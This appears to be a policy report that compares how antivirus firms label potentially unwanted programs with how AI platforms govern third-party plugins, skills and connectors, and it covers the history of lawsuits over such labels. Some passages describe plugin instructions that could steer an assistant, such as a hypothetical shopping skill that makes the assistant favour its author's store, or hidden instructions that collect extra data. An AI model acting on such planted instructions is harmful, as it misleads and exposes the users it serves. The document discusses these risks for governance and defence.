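# Potentially unwanted programs as a precedent for governing third-party plugins to AI assistants

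## What potentially unwanted programs and AI assistant plugins are

A potentially unwanted program (PUP) is software that a security company flags as undesirable without calling it malware. Some companies use the term "potentially unwanted application" (PUA) instead. PUPs include browser toolbars, programs that display ads, installers that bundle extra software, and many other programs that people did not fully intend to install.

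AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now accept optional third-party add-ons. Many work as advertised, but some take more data or authority than the person who installed them expected. "Malware" is the wrong word for these add-ons, as it is for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). Security companies have about two decades of experience with the PUP label, so it could serve as a precedent for governing such add-ons.

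### The PUP label

Suppose a person downloads a free video player from a file-hosting site that has wrapped the player in its own installer. Halfway through installation, a window offers a browser toolbar. The person clicks "Accept", perhaps thinking that the player requires it, and ends up with a toolbar, a new home page and a stream of advertisements. Offering or installing extra software with a program the user wanted is called bundling. Software that earns money by showing advertisements, often chosen by tracking what the user does, is called adware. *Potentially unwanted applications*, a help page from the antivirus company ESET, describes these wrapped installers and how the sites often hide the option to decline.

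The person in this story did click, and nobody broke into the computer. Microsoft defines malware as an application or code that compromises user security, for instance by stealing personal information, locking a device until the owner pays a ransom, or downloading more malware. It states separately that potentially unwanted applications (PUAs) "aren't considered malware".

Explanations of how potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) differ from malware tend to rest on intent or consent. According to *Potentially Unwanted Application*, a notice from Ireland's national computer security response team, CSIRT-IE, a PUA is not technically malware because its makers do not mean it to cause damage. Intent is hard to determine from a program file, though. In *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero focus on how the software is installed.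 Malware mostly installs silently, for example when a web page exploits a flaw in the browser, whereas a PUP is installed with the user's approval, given "consciously or not". Most antivirus companies would class a PUP as malware if it installed itself silently.

Consent is a workable dividing line because an analyst can check whether the installer displayed an offer and waited for a click. It also gives the seller a defense against accusations of intrusion. If a security company called a program with a working "Accept" button malware, the seller could contest the claim, but a milder label still lets the company warn its customers.

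TechTerms' glossary entry *PUP* credits the security company McAfee with creating the term. McAfee's policy requires much more than a click to consent. According to McAfee (2022), users should understand what they are installing and have adequate control over consenting to its risks. The company weighs those risks against the notice, consent and control that the software gives its users. Nominal consent is therefore enough to keep a program out of the malware category, but the program is still a PUP unless users give informed consent and have a way to back out.

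The same idea appears in an early industry definition. In October 2005 the Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups, finalised its account of "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies". As The Register (2005) reported, the coalition meant technologies that reach users without "appropriate" consent, or that impair users' control over three things:

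- changes to their experience, privacy or security
- the use of their computer's resources, including which programs are on it
- the collection and distribution of their personal information

That definition depends mainly on the word "appropriate", and reasonable people can disagree about what is appropriate. The line between PUPs and malware is also unclear. TechTerms calls most PUPs spyware or adware, while TechTarget's *What is a potentially unwanted program PUP* includes spyware among PUPs but also defines it as malware. Microsoft has a separate category for "unwanted software", in addition to malware and PUAs.

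"Potentially" also matters, because some people do want the toolbar. ESET acknowledges that a user may feel the benefits of such a program outweigh the risks, and for that reason places PUAs in a lower-risk category than trojans or worms. Its product lets the user remove a detected PUA, ignore the warning, or exclude the program from future detection. Microsoft describes a similar warning in Windows, after which the user decides whether to go ahead. In these products, the label mainly lets users reconsider a choice that they were rushed through during installation, rather than banning the program.

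### Plugins to AI assistants

On its own, the language model behind an AI assistant produces text. To search a mailbox, edit a file or book a meeting, the assistant needs tools and instructions, many of which come from outside companies or volunteers. This report uses "plugin" broadly to mean any optional third-party add-on to an assistant. The host platform is the company or project whose assistant runs the plugin, and a registry is a public catalogue where people find and install plugins.

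The names for add-ons are less consistent across products. *@skills* (2026) compares three coding assistants. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a plugin is a folder that bundles skills with other components. OpenAI's Codex lists plugins and skills side by side, and Cursor treats skills as one of seven parallel categories. It is therefore more useful to classify add-ons by what they can access than by what they are called.

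A **skill** is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an assistant loads to do a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills work. The package contains a text file named SKILL.md and may also contain scripts and reference material. When the skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full instructions into its context window, the text that the model works from. Those instructions can direct it to read files, run commands, call outside services, store information for later and send messages. Because most of a skill is ordinary language, the danger often comes from what the instructions direct the agent to do, and the package may contain no malicious program file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) also points out that the source code of a bundled script never enters the context window, so the agent acts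 on the script's output without seeing how the script produced it.

A **connector** gives an assistant tools or data, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The program that supplies the tools, called an MCP server, may run on the provider's machines or on the user's computer. The protocol does not require a server on the user's computer to be isolated from the user's files. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* warns that local servers have the same permissions as any other program the user runs.

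Connectors increasingly take actions as well as look things up. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

The assistant also sends information to the provider. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists what a connected app may receive: relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories ChatGPT has saved about the user, an IP address, device details and an approximate location. Not every app receives all of this. The provider handles whatever it receives under its own privacy policy.

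An **action** lets an assistant call a web service whose addresses and functions the developer has described in advance. OpenAI's original ChatGPT plugins worked in much the same way. The code ran on the provider's infrastructure, and the plugin could reach only the addresses named in its manifest, so it had less power than a script on the user's own computer. Actions became a feature of custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI is now retiring in favour of a newer kind of plugin.

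**Browser extensions** run inside the browser. Depending on the permissions the user grants, they can read and alter the pages the user visits, including a page where the user is talking to an assistant. They are the plugins closest to the old toolbars, and some are the same sort of product with an AI feature added.

Adding a plugin takes little effort. In ChatGPT, a person opens the plugin directory, selects an entry, reviews the apps it includes, presses "Install plugin" and signs in to any outside account the plugin needs. Claude's menus lead to a similar "Add" button. For a single connector, Anthropic tells users to review the description and capabilities before clicking "Connect". Coding agents also accept skills that someone has copied into the right folder.

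Once a person has installed a plugin, they may not have to choose it again. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant to a request. A plugin may therefore be less noticeable than a toolbar, which stays in view at the top of the browser.

### Four kinds of grey-area conduct

Host platforms look for malicious plugins. Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins for Enterprise plan customers and returns a result of pass, warn or fail. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan looks for packages built to misuse their access and will not catch a skill whose behaviour is merely unwelcome. The scan does not cover MCP servers.

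That leaves a large middle ground. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that ESET analysed roughly 900,000 skills and flagged about 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. ESET therefore flagged around eight times as many skills as suspicious as it did as malicious, though a suspicious skill is not necessarily an unwanted one. Most of what a PUP-style label might cover falls into four kinds of conduct.

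**Collecting more data than the task needs.** Toolbars that recorded every page a person visited are the classic PUP example. For assistants, *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks for a reply to one email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. If its owner has given it broad access, that request can expose the rest of the mailbox, the contact list, calendar entries, local files and stored preferences. The example is illustrative, not measured, and much of the excess comes from how the owner configured the agent. A plugin's author can still exploit this excess access, because the software works with whatever access it has while the person is thinking about the task.

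**Sending data to undisclosed parties.** Microsoft's PUA categories include software that transmits users' activities to other services for marketing research. Sending data to an outside company is often a plugin's purpose, so the transfer alone is weak evidence that the plugin is unwanted. Koc and colleagues consider it legitimate for a skill to summarise email and send the summary to a channel the user has configured. If the same skill also sent a copy to an analytics firm that its description didn't mention, the technical operation would be nearly the same, but the user would have agreed only to the first delivery.

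Adware promotes its author's interests openly, with banners and pop-ups, but a plugin could do so through the assistant's answers. As a hypothetical example, a shopping skill might contain an instruction to favour its author's store, and the person would then read a recommendation that seemed to come from the assistant itself. The adware rules may need rewriting to cover such cases, because Microsoft requires an advertisement to carry the name of the program that presented it, and a slanted answer has no such label.

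Both PUPs and plugins can arrive or stay on a computer without the user clearly choosing them. PUPs usually arrive bundled with other software and are awkward to remove. Plugins are often designed as bundles. According to OpenAI, when a person uninstalls a plugin from Codex, the apps that came with it stay installed until the person removes them in ChatGPT. With Claude, a person may add a plugin in the web chat, where local servers do not run. If that person later signs in to Claude Code with the same account, the plugin carries over and runs in full on their computer. Anthropic documents this and provides a setting to stop it, so it is far from a hidden opt-out, but a person who agreed to the web version may not have expected the plugin to run on their computer.

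In workplaces, the organisation's wishes can count over the user's. An organisation can make a Claude plugin compulsory for its members, who then cannot turn it off. Similarly, Microsoft lists torrent software as a potentially unwanted application (PUA) for enterprises only.

None of this conduct is always improper. *Safety and Operations*, the documentation for OpenClaw's public registry, ClawHub, acknowledges that useful tools often need credentials and local commands, and describes an audit that checks whether that power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". McAfee's tests of notice, consent and control largely overlap with these criteria.

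### What the evidence has to answer

Very little published work discusses the analogy directly. The only explicit comparison found so far is a short passage in which Koc and colleagues liken some blocked skills to PUAs, though others may exist. ESET's Tony Anscombe, speaking to Expert Insights, instead compared public skills to open-source code without the benefit of community oversight. The case for the PUP precedent therefore depends on five questions about how the label has performed and what plugins are like.

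1. Can different classifiers agree on what belongs in the category? If two companies reach opposite verdicts on the same program, the warning a person sees depends on which product that person happens to run.
2. Can they apply the label without being sued or favouring themselves? A warning costs the seller money, which gives the seller a reason to go to court. Host platforms have an added conflict of interest, since Anthropic, for one, builds plugins of its own and runs a directory that also carries other companies' plugins.
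3. Does the label change what users and sellers do? A person who clicked through the toolbar offer may click through the warning too, and a seller may change just enough to escape detection.
4. Does it help regulators act? A private company's label has no legal force of its own. It could still give an enforcement agency definitions and evidence, and it matters how many years pass between the first complaints, the label and any penalty.
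5. Do plugins share the features that made the label work? An antivirus company could examine a fixed file on a customer's computer. A connector may run on a distant server whose owner can alter it at any time, and the effect of a skill depends partly on the assistant that reads it.

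## Written rules of antivirus companies and AI platforms

Two security companies are more likely to agree on what counts as a PUP if both have written down their tests. That work was at an early stage in 2005. In April Microsoft published more detailed criteria for "potentially unwanted software", before releasing its Windows AntiSpyware product. Cherry (2005), in *Spyware Taxonomy Evolving*, expected the criteria to keep changing as Microsoft balanced the interests of users and software developers. By July critics were questioning how the company applied them.

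### The 2005 dispute over adware bundlers

That month Sunbelt Software, which made the anti-spyware program CounterSpy, lowered its rating of several programs from the adware company WhenU to "low" and changed its default advice to users from "remove" to "ignore". Microsoft had recently done the same for several adware vendors, most prominently for Gator's GAIN software. Seltzer (2005), in *Adware Tries to Climb Out of the Muck*, complained that Microsoft cited consistency with its own standards without explaining how GAIN met them. Sunbelt did explain its decision, saying that WhenU had reworked some of its programs and they no longer met Sunbelt's criteria for removal.

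One of those programs, ClockSync, displayed no ads but could install SaveNow, a WhenU product that showed pop-up ads based on a person's browsing. Sunbelt had left SaveNow's rating unchanged. It explained that it routinely rated "adware bundlers" like ClockSync as low.

Eric Howes, a consultant to Sunbelt, thought it would be an overreaction to treat an otherwise innocuous program as severely as the adware it installs. Seltzer added that a CounterSpy user would presumably see the more serious rating if SaveNow was installed. But SaveNow would already be on the computer by then, and a warning about ClockSync might have kept it off.

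Howes and Seltzer agreed that bundlers as a group might deserve a higher rating, and Seltzer suggested adding a level between "ignore" and "remove". He also reconsidered his earlier criticism of Symantec, which had proposed scoring programs. For example, a score of eight or above could mean deletion, a score from four to seven could mean a recommendation to remove the program, and a score below four could mean "ignore".

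Companies have since dealt with bundlers in different ways. Microsoft now treats bundling alone as grounds for the PUA label. McAfee holds every bundled installer to the same rules as the main one. Under the *Hostile Downloaders* rule of Google Play, the Android app store, Google may label an otherwise harmless app if at least 5% of the apps it downloads are unwanted software and Google has observed at least 500 downloads. Two analysts with the same download records would get the same percentage, but Google may also apply the label if there is reason to believe that someone created the app to spread unwanted software.

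### The Anti-Spyware Coalition's risk model

Security companies also tried to agree on their criteria through the Anti-Spyware Coalition. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, convened the coalition, whose members included Microsoft and McAfee. News On 6's *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks* reported that the coalition's definition avoided a key dispute about adware by placing such software under the broad heading "Spyware and Other Potentially Unwanted Technologies".

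Alongside the definition, the coalition published a draft "risk model", which ranked common practices as high, medium or low risk. BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* gives examples:

- **High risk:** installing a program without permission, intercepting email or instant messages, or showing ads while hiding which program produced them.
- **Medium risk:** changing the browser's home page.
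- **Low risk:** collecting data about consumers with cookies.

The model also ranked forms of consent by strength. Downloading a program manually counted as strong consent, while accepting a complicated licence agreement counted as weak consent. The coalition acknowledged that many of the same technologies were useful when users had notice, consent and control. Tracking could personalise a service, for example, and remote control could let a technician repair a computer.

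The Anti-Spyware Coalition released the final version of its risk model on January 12, 2006, according to CIPPIC's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Releases Final "Risk Model" Document* (2006). The 16-page document gave no formula for turning its factors into a verdict. In MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines*, Sean Sundwall of the adware company 180solutions, which was suing a security company over the rating it had received, accepted most of the factors but said that security companies had enough latitude "to make them meaningless". David McGuire, the spokesman for the Center for Democracy and Technology, replied that the coalition wanted to clarify how companies identified dangerous behaviour, not to make their products uniform.

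Other critics feared that a fixed definition would show developers what to avoid and so legitimise software that was still unwanted. According to EDUCAUSE's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Risk Model Description*, the coalition kept its definition loose for that reason. A precise threshold would have given 180solutions the certainty it wanted, but it would also have given less scrupulous sellers a limit to work around. Under the looser definition, however, two companies could apply the same factors and reach opposite verdicts.

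The guidelines had no legal weight, as MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines* noted, so they could have influence only if companies chose to use them. At least one company, EnigmaSoft, still does, and its *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria* lists the risk model among the sources for its own rules. The coalition later drafted best practices as well. CAUCE, an anti-spam group that took part, described them as an attempt to go beyond defining what was unwanted and improve the marketplace.

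### Where the current PUP rules disagree

McAfee, Microsoft and Google all require software to disclose what it does and to uninstall cleanly, but their disclosure tests are not equally strict. Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* requires an installer to describe all of a program's main functions in plain language that is easy to read on screen. McAfee also wants users to understand the software accurately, but it accepts licence agreements and privacy policies as ways to obtain consent. A seller who mentions tracking only in a long licence would fail Google's test but might pass McAfee's.

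The companies disagree most about bundling. Suppose the installer for a free video player offers one optional toolbar from another company, explains what the toolbar does and provides a clear "Decline" button. Google allows this as long as the user can skip the whole bundle or any part of it. McAfee allows it too, if the installer shows the licence information first and does not swap the positions of "Accept" and "Decline" between offers. Microsoft would class the installer as a PUA because its "bundling software" category covers programs that offer to install another company's software, with no exception for honest offers.

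Microsoft treats advertising similarly. Its separate rules for "unwanted software" require an advertisement to name its source and be easy to close. The PUA category of "advertising software" covers any program that shows promotions inside other software, so a program could label every advertisement properly and still be a PUA. McAfee permits pop-ups and inserted advertisements if the user has consented, and Google permits inserted advertisements if inserting them is the program's stated purpose.

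McAfee and Google mostly test conduct, so a seller can often avoid the label by disclosing more and asking users first. Microsoft's PUA categories mostly describe kinds of product, so better disclosure would not help the seller of a bundle. In 2013 Microsoft reduced the number of criteria it used, and Johnson, who presented the change for the company, explained that it did not want to be the "Internet-police".

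One of Microsoft's seven PUA categories, "poor industry reputation," covers programs that trusted security providers detect. When Microsoft and another company agree about a program, Microsoft may simply have followed the other company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent verdicts would be. Outside opinion also counts at Malwarebytes, whose *PUP Reconsideration Information* includes predominantly negative user ratings among the grounds for detection.

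McAfee has the longest list of privacy requirements. Software must get informed consent before it collects personal information or tracks browsing, chats or keystrokes, and tracking software must show a notice while it is running. Neither McAfee nor Google limits how much a program may collect once the user has consented. McAfee requires software to tell users about automatic updates, while Google wants users to have a chance to approve significant ones.

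The removal rules differ mainly in detail. Google forbids sellers to charge for removing a program and requires that no part of it keep running afterwards. McAfee forbids sellers to demand an email address before removal and requires the program to reverse its changes to important system settings. Microsoft expects programs to use the standard Windows uninstall features.

A program that fails these tests may face anything from a block to a warning that the user can override, like Microsoft's in Windows. McAfee may block a program that fails to meet all of its criteria. If one distributor uses spam or another objectionable method, McAfee may also detect copies that others distributed properly, since scanners cannot always tell them apart. Google shows warnings in browsers and on Android phones. When it extended its policy to more apps that collect personal data without consent, it gave developers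 60 days to comply, Security Affairs reported. Under its *Unwanted software* rules for advertisers, Google gives at least seven days' warning before suspending an account.

A seller who disputes a label must usually appeal to the company that applied it. McAfee has a dispute form, and Malwarebytes provides an email address. Microsoft invites people to submit software for analysis, but its criteria don't include a separate appeal process for sellers. None of the three companies' rules provide for an outside reviewer. McAfee and Microsoft also reserve the right to change their criteria without notice.

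### Evidence that Microsoft applies its rules

Microsoft's detection notices show that the company applies the PUA label to named products. The notice for CandyOpen, which Microsoft does not consider malware, lists serious conduct, including changing the computer's boot settings and stopping Windows Update. Other notices give much less detail. Of 15 that Microsoft published together, six list specific changes the program makes to a computer. The other nine describe what such applications can or might do in general, though six of those add that Microsoft had seen the program install software the user might not have intended. A seller who received one of the general notices would have little to correct or contest.

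The only figures on scale come from Microsoft. Tanmay Ganacharya, who ran security research for Windows Defender, said that updated criteria had protected tens of millions of customers in a year. Most of the blocked applications described themselves as system optimizers, according to The Daily Swig's *Tens of millions of users said to have benefited from Redmond’s anti-crapware*. That fits Microsoft's written rule against programs that make alarming claims about a device's health and require payment for a fix. It is good evidence that Microsoft enforced the rule, but it doesn't show how often the company mislabelled acceptable programs.

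### What AI platforms require of plugins

Antivirus companies wrote most of these rules for software that people could get anywhere on the web, but AI platforms run their own directories and can reject a plugin before listing it. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share, and Anthropic's *Software Directory Policy* applies to Claude's directories. Google's *Program Policies* cover browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store, and OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* covers ClawHub.

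**Data collection.** Three of the four platforms limit data collection even when the user consents, which makes them stricter than the PUP rules. OpenAI bans plugins from collecting payment card data, protected health information, government identifiers and passwords, and it doesn't allow their tools to request the full conversation "just in case". Anthropic forbids plugins to collect extraneous conversation data, even for logging, or to extract data from Claude's memory or a user's uploaded files. Google tightened its rules for Chrome extensions on August 1, 2026, and any data an extension collects must now be strictly necessary for its single disclosed purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*).

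ClawHub relies more on disclosure. OpenClaw bans covert monitoring and the use of leaked data, but a skill may ask for credentials if its listing declares them. A plugin that collects an API key, a secret code that gives access to an online service, would therefore break OpenAI's rule but could be acceptable on ClawHub. Microsoft's and Google's rules conflict in much the same way over an honest bundle.

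OpenAI bans plugin descriptions that instruct the model to prefer one plugin over others. Anthropic forbids plugins from interfering with Claude's use of other tools unless the user wants them to, and it bans hidden or encoded instructions. The PUP rules have no direct equivalent to these limits on influencing the assistant. The closest is probably the rule against changing a browser's default search engine without consent, which also protects the user's choice of provider.

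**Advertising.** OpenAI and Anthropic ban advertisements in plugins, and Anthropic also bans sponsored content and paid product placements. Google allows advertisements in Chrome extensions if they appear in context or name their source, and if users can easily remove them. An extension may insert an affiliate link, which earns its developer a commission, only after the user takes a related action and only if the user gets a direct benefit, such as a discount. OpenClaw bans spam bots and fake engagement on ClawHub but has no general rule about advertisements in skills.

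Google also bans developers from bundling other extensions or offers into the same installation. It recommends splitting up toolbars with many functions so that people can choose the ones they want. By contrast, Anthropic does not accept skills as separate submissions and tells developers to bundle them in a plugin. Such a bundle can consist entirely of the developer's own work, so it does not necessarily resemble an adware bundle. But Anthropic also lets plugins connect to any approved connector in its directory, and its policy does not require developers to let users refuse individual components.

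**Disclosure.** OpenAI requires a privacy policy that covers the kinds of data collected, the purposes, the recipients and how long the developer keeps the data. Anthropic requires a similar policy from any developer whose software collects user data or connects to a remote service. Unlike Google's PUP policy, neither requires the developer to put all of this on the installation screen. Chrome's rule is closer to the PUP policy, because Google's *Disclosure Requirements* require an extension that handles user data to disclose this prominently and get consent before installation. Until August 2026, this rule applied only to data not closely related to the extension's advertised functions.

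**Review before listing.** OpenAI verifies the developer's identity, scans skills automatically and requires a working demo account for connectors that need a login. Developers must also mark whether each tool only reads data or can change or destroy something. Anthropic also requires a test account and reviews software before and after listing it. Its directory separates "verified" from "community" connectors, but Anthropic warns that verification is not a security audit. Google can reject a Chrome extension if reviewers cannot determine everything it does from the submitted code.

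There is some evidence that these reviews take place. Anthropic organises its checklist for developers around the most common reasons for rejection. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) acknowledged that a surge in submissions had lengthened review times and announced a default limit of two extensions per publisher. Neither source gives a rejection rate. The independent privacy audits address whether listed plugins comply.

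Chrome has the most developed rules on changes after review. An extension may fetch data from a remote server, but its program logic must be in the package that Google reviewed. Since August 2026, developers must also tell users if their data practices change after installation. Anthropic similarly forbids plugins from directing Claude to fetch new behavioural instructions from elsewhere. OpenClaw bans skills that run the newest version of an outside package without a clear way to review it.

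Remote connectors, which their owners can alter at any time, are harder to control. OpenAI can remove a previously approved plugin that breaks its rules, but its guidelines do not require developers to notify users of changes. Anthropic acknowledges in its Claude Code plugin directory notice, which agskills.dev's *access* reproduces, that it "cannot verify" that plugins will work as intended or that they won't change.

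**Enforcement and appeals.** For a minor violation, Google warns the developer of a Chrome extension and sets a deadline. For a more serious one, it removes the extension immediately, and in extreme cases it does not notify the developer, according to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*. Developers may appeal each decision once. Since April 2026, they have been able to appeal from their dashboard, as Google's *A smarter, faster appeals process* (2026) announced.

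Anthropic reserves the right to remove software at any time and for any reason, though it gives developers an email address for escalations. OpenAI's guidelines mention an appeal only for problems with the labels on a plugin's tools. ClawHub can hide a listing or ban its publisher. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, holders of banned accounts can submit an appeal form, and publishers can upload a corrected version of a blocked plugin. As with the PUP label, the organisation that made the decision also hears the complaint.

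### Which PUP tests appear in plugin rules

The table compares the main PUP tests with the duties that each platform's rules place on plugin developers.

| PUP test | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude | Chrome Web Store | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate description of functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No hidden behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of data collection | In a privacy policy | In a privacy policy | Prominently, before installation | Credentials and permissions only |
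| Consent to data collection | For sensitive data | Missing | Yes | Only for some uses |
| Choice to refuse bundled extras | Missing | Missing | Bundled offers banned | Missing |
| Advertisements identify their source | Advertisements banned | Advertisements banned | Yes, or shown in context | Missing |
| Notice while software is active | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Complete removal | Missing | Missing | Partly: device settings must be reversible | Missing |
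| Notice of later changes | Missing | Missing | For data practices | Accurate changelogs advised |
| Formal middle category | No | Only a "warn" result in Enterprise scans | No | Yes |

Users may still be protected when the rules don't place a duty on developers, because the platform may do the job itself. ChatGPT, for example, has its own button for uninstalling plugins. But uninstalling a plugin may not undo everything it did. The plugin may still have access to an outside account, and its provider may still hold the user's data. A skill may also have changed files or saved information in the assistant's memory. The PUP rules on removal would cover changed settings on the user's computer, but they barely address data on a remote server. OpenAI requires developers to state how long they keep data, but this doesn't guarantee that they delete it.

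### ClawHub's middle category

ClawHub is the only one of the four platforms with a formal middle category that all users can see. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes four main results: "Pass", "Review", "Warn" and "Malicious". "Review" means that users should read the findings before installing a plugin, which may still be legitimate. "Warn" means that there is a high-impact concern and users should be extra careful. These two levels fill much the same gap that Seltzer saw between "ignore" and "remove".

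ClawHub rates risk separately from the audit result, as low, medium or high, according to how much power a plugin would have in normal use. A skill that publishes posts through someone's account might get "Review" with medium risk even if it does only what its description says. The audit combines a scanner called SkillSpector, malware reports from VirusTotal and ClawHub's own analysis. The main test is whether the plugin's description, requested access and actual content match what a user would reasonably expect.

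PUP criteria mostly concern how a seller treats the user, but "Review" can apply to an honest plugin just because it is powerful. "Review" is therefore often closer to an advisory than to a PUP label, since an advisory warns about a risky property without accusing the author of wrongdoing.

ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026) shows a "suspicious" verdict, dated April 30, 2026, for ClawGuard, a skill that monitors OpenClaw and restarts it when needed. VirusTotal's automated analysis found that the skill installs a permanent background service, changes OpenClaw's configuration and can send error logs to a destination the user chooses. The analysis found that these capabilities matched the skill's stated purpose, but rated the skill "suspicious" rather than "benign" or "malicious" because someone could exploit them if the assistant or its inputs were compromised.

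The verdict shows that a middle label was in use on ClawHub, although one case cannot show how consistently. It also shows how such a label could lose its meaning. If an honest monitoring tool and a skill that quietly sends data to advertisers are both labeled "suspicious", users have to read the findings to tell them apart.

Chrome handles undesirable but allowed extensions less visibly. Its *Program Policies* let Google decline to feature an extension that breaks no explicit rule, for instance because its developer has misled people in the past. The extension stays available, but someone who finds it through a direct link gets no warning about that history.

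## Lawsuits and threats over the label

A seller who disputes a PUP label can appeal to the company that applied it or threaten to sue. Benjamin Edelman's *Threats Against Spyware Detectors, Removers, and Critics* lists the publicly known cases in a table last updated in February 2018. Edelman studied spyware, worked as an expert for opponents of spyware companies, and was the target of two of the demands.

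The table contains 14 lawsuits and 32 demands. A typical demand is a letter telling a security company or a critic to stop calling a program spyware or adware. Counting each listed target separately gives 38 demands, because a few went to several targets.

### How the targets responded

The counts below group Edelman's entries by what he recorded about the disputed label, article or web page. "Softened" means the target still covered the software, but in terms more favourable to the seller.

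| Recorded outcome | Lawsuits | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3 | 16 |
| Softened | 0 | 4 |
| Removed, then restored | 0 | 1 |
| Removed or suspended | 2 | 3 |
| Unclear, or no label at issue | 9 | 8 |

Targets did not back down in 19 of the 29 entries with a clear outcome, and no entry records a court judgment against them. In November 2005 the adware company 180solutions sued the security company Zone Labs, then dropped the suit. Zone Labs said it had not changed its classification. After Hotbar, another adware company, apparently told Symantec to stop calling Hotbar's software adware, Symantec went to court first, asking for a declaration that it could continue. Symantec dropped the case once Hotbar accepted that Symantec would keep detecting the software.

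Targets with less money sometimes gave in. In June 2006 the website Webdefenders took down an article about a maker of alleged spyware and posted a note saying that it stood by its findings but lacked the resources to defend itself. After a demand letter in 2013, a YouTube reviewer temporarily suspended a video criticising SpyHunter, an anti-malware program from Enigma Software Group.

An anti-spyware company could also win in court and still drop the label. New.net sued Lavasoft, the maker of the anti-spyware program Ad-Aware, in May 2003. The court dismissed some of the claims because the First Amendment protected Lavasoft's detection, and it ordered New.net to pay Lavasoft's legal fees. Yet Lavasoft removed New.net from its detections in August 2004, according to its change log, five months before New.net abandoned its appeals. Edelman gives no reason for the removal. Lavasoft also stopped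 detecting Enigma's products after a settlement, according to Enigma.

Edelman's table probably understates how often companies gave in to pressure to withdraw a label. He included a withdrawn label only if the company mentioned pressure from the seller, so the table omits companies that quietly delisted a program. Many threats also stayed confidential. Some of those may have failed, but a company that gave in had more reason to keep quiet than one that refused. The table also omits some public cases, including Enigma's 2016 lawsuit against Malwarebytes, which became the most important case.

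### Claria and WhenU in 2005

Claria, the adware company formerly called Gator, got different results from different security companies in 2005. In March it appealed its classification in PestPatrol, an anti-spyware program from Computer Associates. According to Edelman, Computer Associates removed Claria from its detection database and then put it back. The new entries repeatedly used the harsher word "spyware", where the old ones had used only "adware".

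In April Claria asked McAfee to change its detection criteria and complained about being called a "top threat of 2004". A press release then announced that McAfee had acknowledged Claria was not malicious. But McAfee continued to detect the software as adware and to describe its advertising features.

Edelman's table omits that Microsoft changed Claria's GAIN software to "ignore" that year, and that Sunbelt did the same for several WhenU programs. Neither company said it had acted because of a legal threat, and Sunbelt cited changes that WhenU had made.

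A security company may therefore delist a program because the program has improved or because the company fears a lawsuit. If WhenU did improve its software to escape the "remove" advice, Sunbelt's label worked as intended. But when a company delists a program only to avoid a lawsuit, users lose the warning and the software is as intrusive as before. Outsiders can tell the two cases apart only if the company explains which of its criteria the program now passes and someone can check that it does.

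### Section 230 and Zango v. Kaspersky

In the United States, security companies found their strongest legal protection in a law that Congress passed mainly to shield children from pornography. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for its users' posts because it moderated them. That gave companies a reason not to filter anything. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 removed this disincentive, and two of its provisions deal with blocking:

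- **Section 230(c)(2)(A)** protects a provider that acts "in good faith" to restrict access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
- **Section 230(c)(2)(B)** protects a provider that gives other people "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. It does not mention good faith.

An antivirus program seems to fit the second provision, since it gives customers a tool for blocking things. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, was the first appeals court to consider this question. Zango, formerly 180solutions, brought the case. The company gave people free videos, games and music if they agreed to see advertisements while browsing, and had already settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its installation practices.

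Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them, and Zango complained that users had no real choice. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), Zango alleged that the warnings kept returning even after a user ticked a box to stop them, and that a user who clicked "Allow" on a download then got a second warning that made installation impossible. Zango contrasted this with McAfee and Symantec, whose products let users ignore the warnings.

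The court ruled for Kaspersky. It reasoned that Section 230 covers providers of filtering software whose customers connect to a shared server, as Kaspersky's did for updates. Kaspersky had therefore made available the technical means to block what it considered malware. The court did not need to decide whether users could override the block, and said that an unhappy customer could uninstall Kaspersky and buy something less restrictive.

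But the ruling did not decide whether adware counts as "otherwise objectionable" or whether the second provision contains an unwritten requirement of good faith, because Zango had raised both questions too late. Some of Kaspersky's supporters, a group that included McAfee, Sunbelt and the Anti-Spyware Coalition, had argued for such a requirement.

Judge Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company might use the immunity to block content "for anticompetitive purposes or merely at its malicious whim". He imagined a web browser that secretly removed search results critical of the browser's maker or favourable to its competitors. Users who did not know about the blocking would have no reason to switch products. Fisher thought that Congress probably hadn't meant to protect such conduct, but that the wording of the statute might protect it anyway.

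### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

Enigma had complained repeatedly by 2016. It accounts for eight of the 46 entries in Edelman's table, more than any other company. It competed with Malwarebytes, and for eight years neither company's software had flagged the other's.

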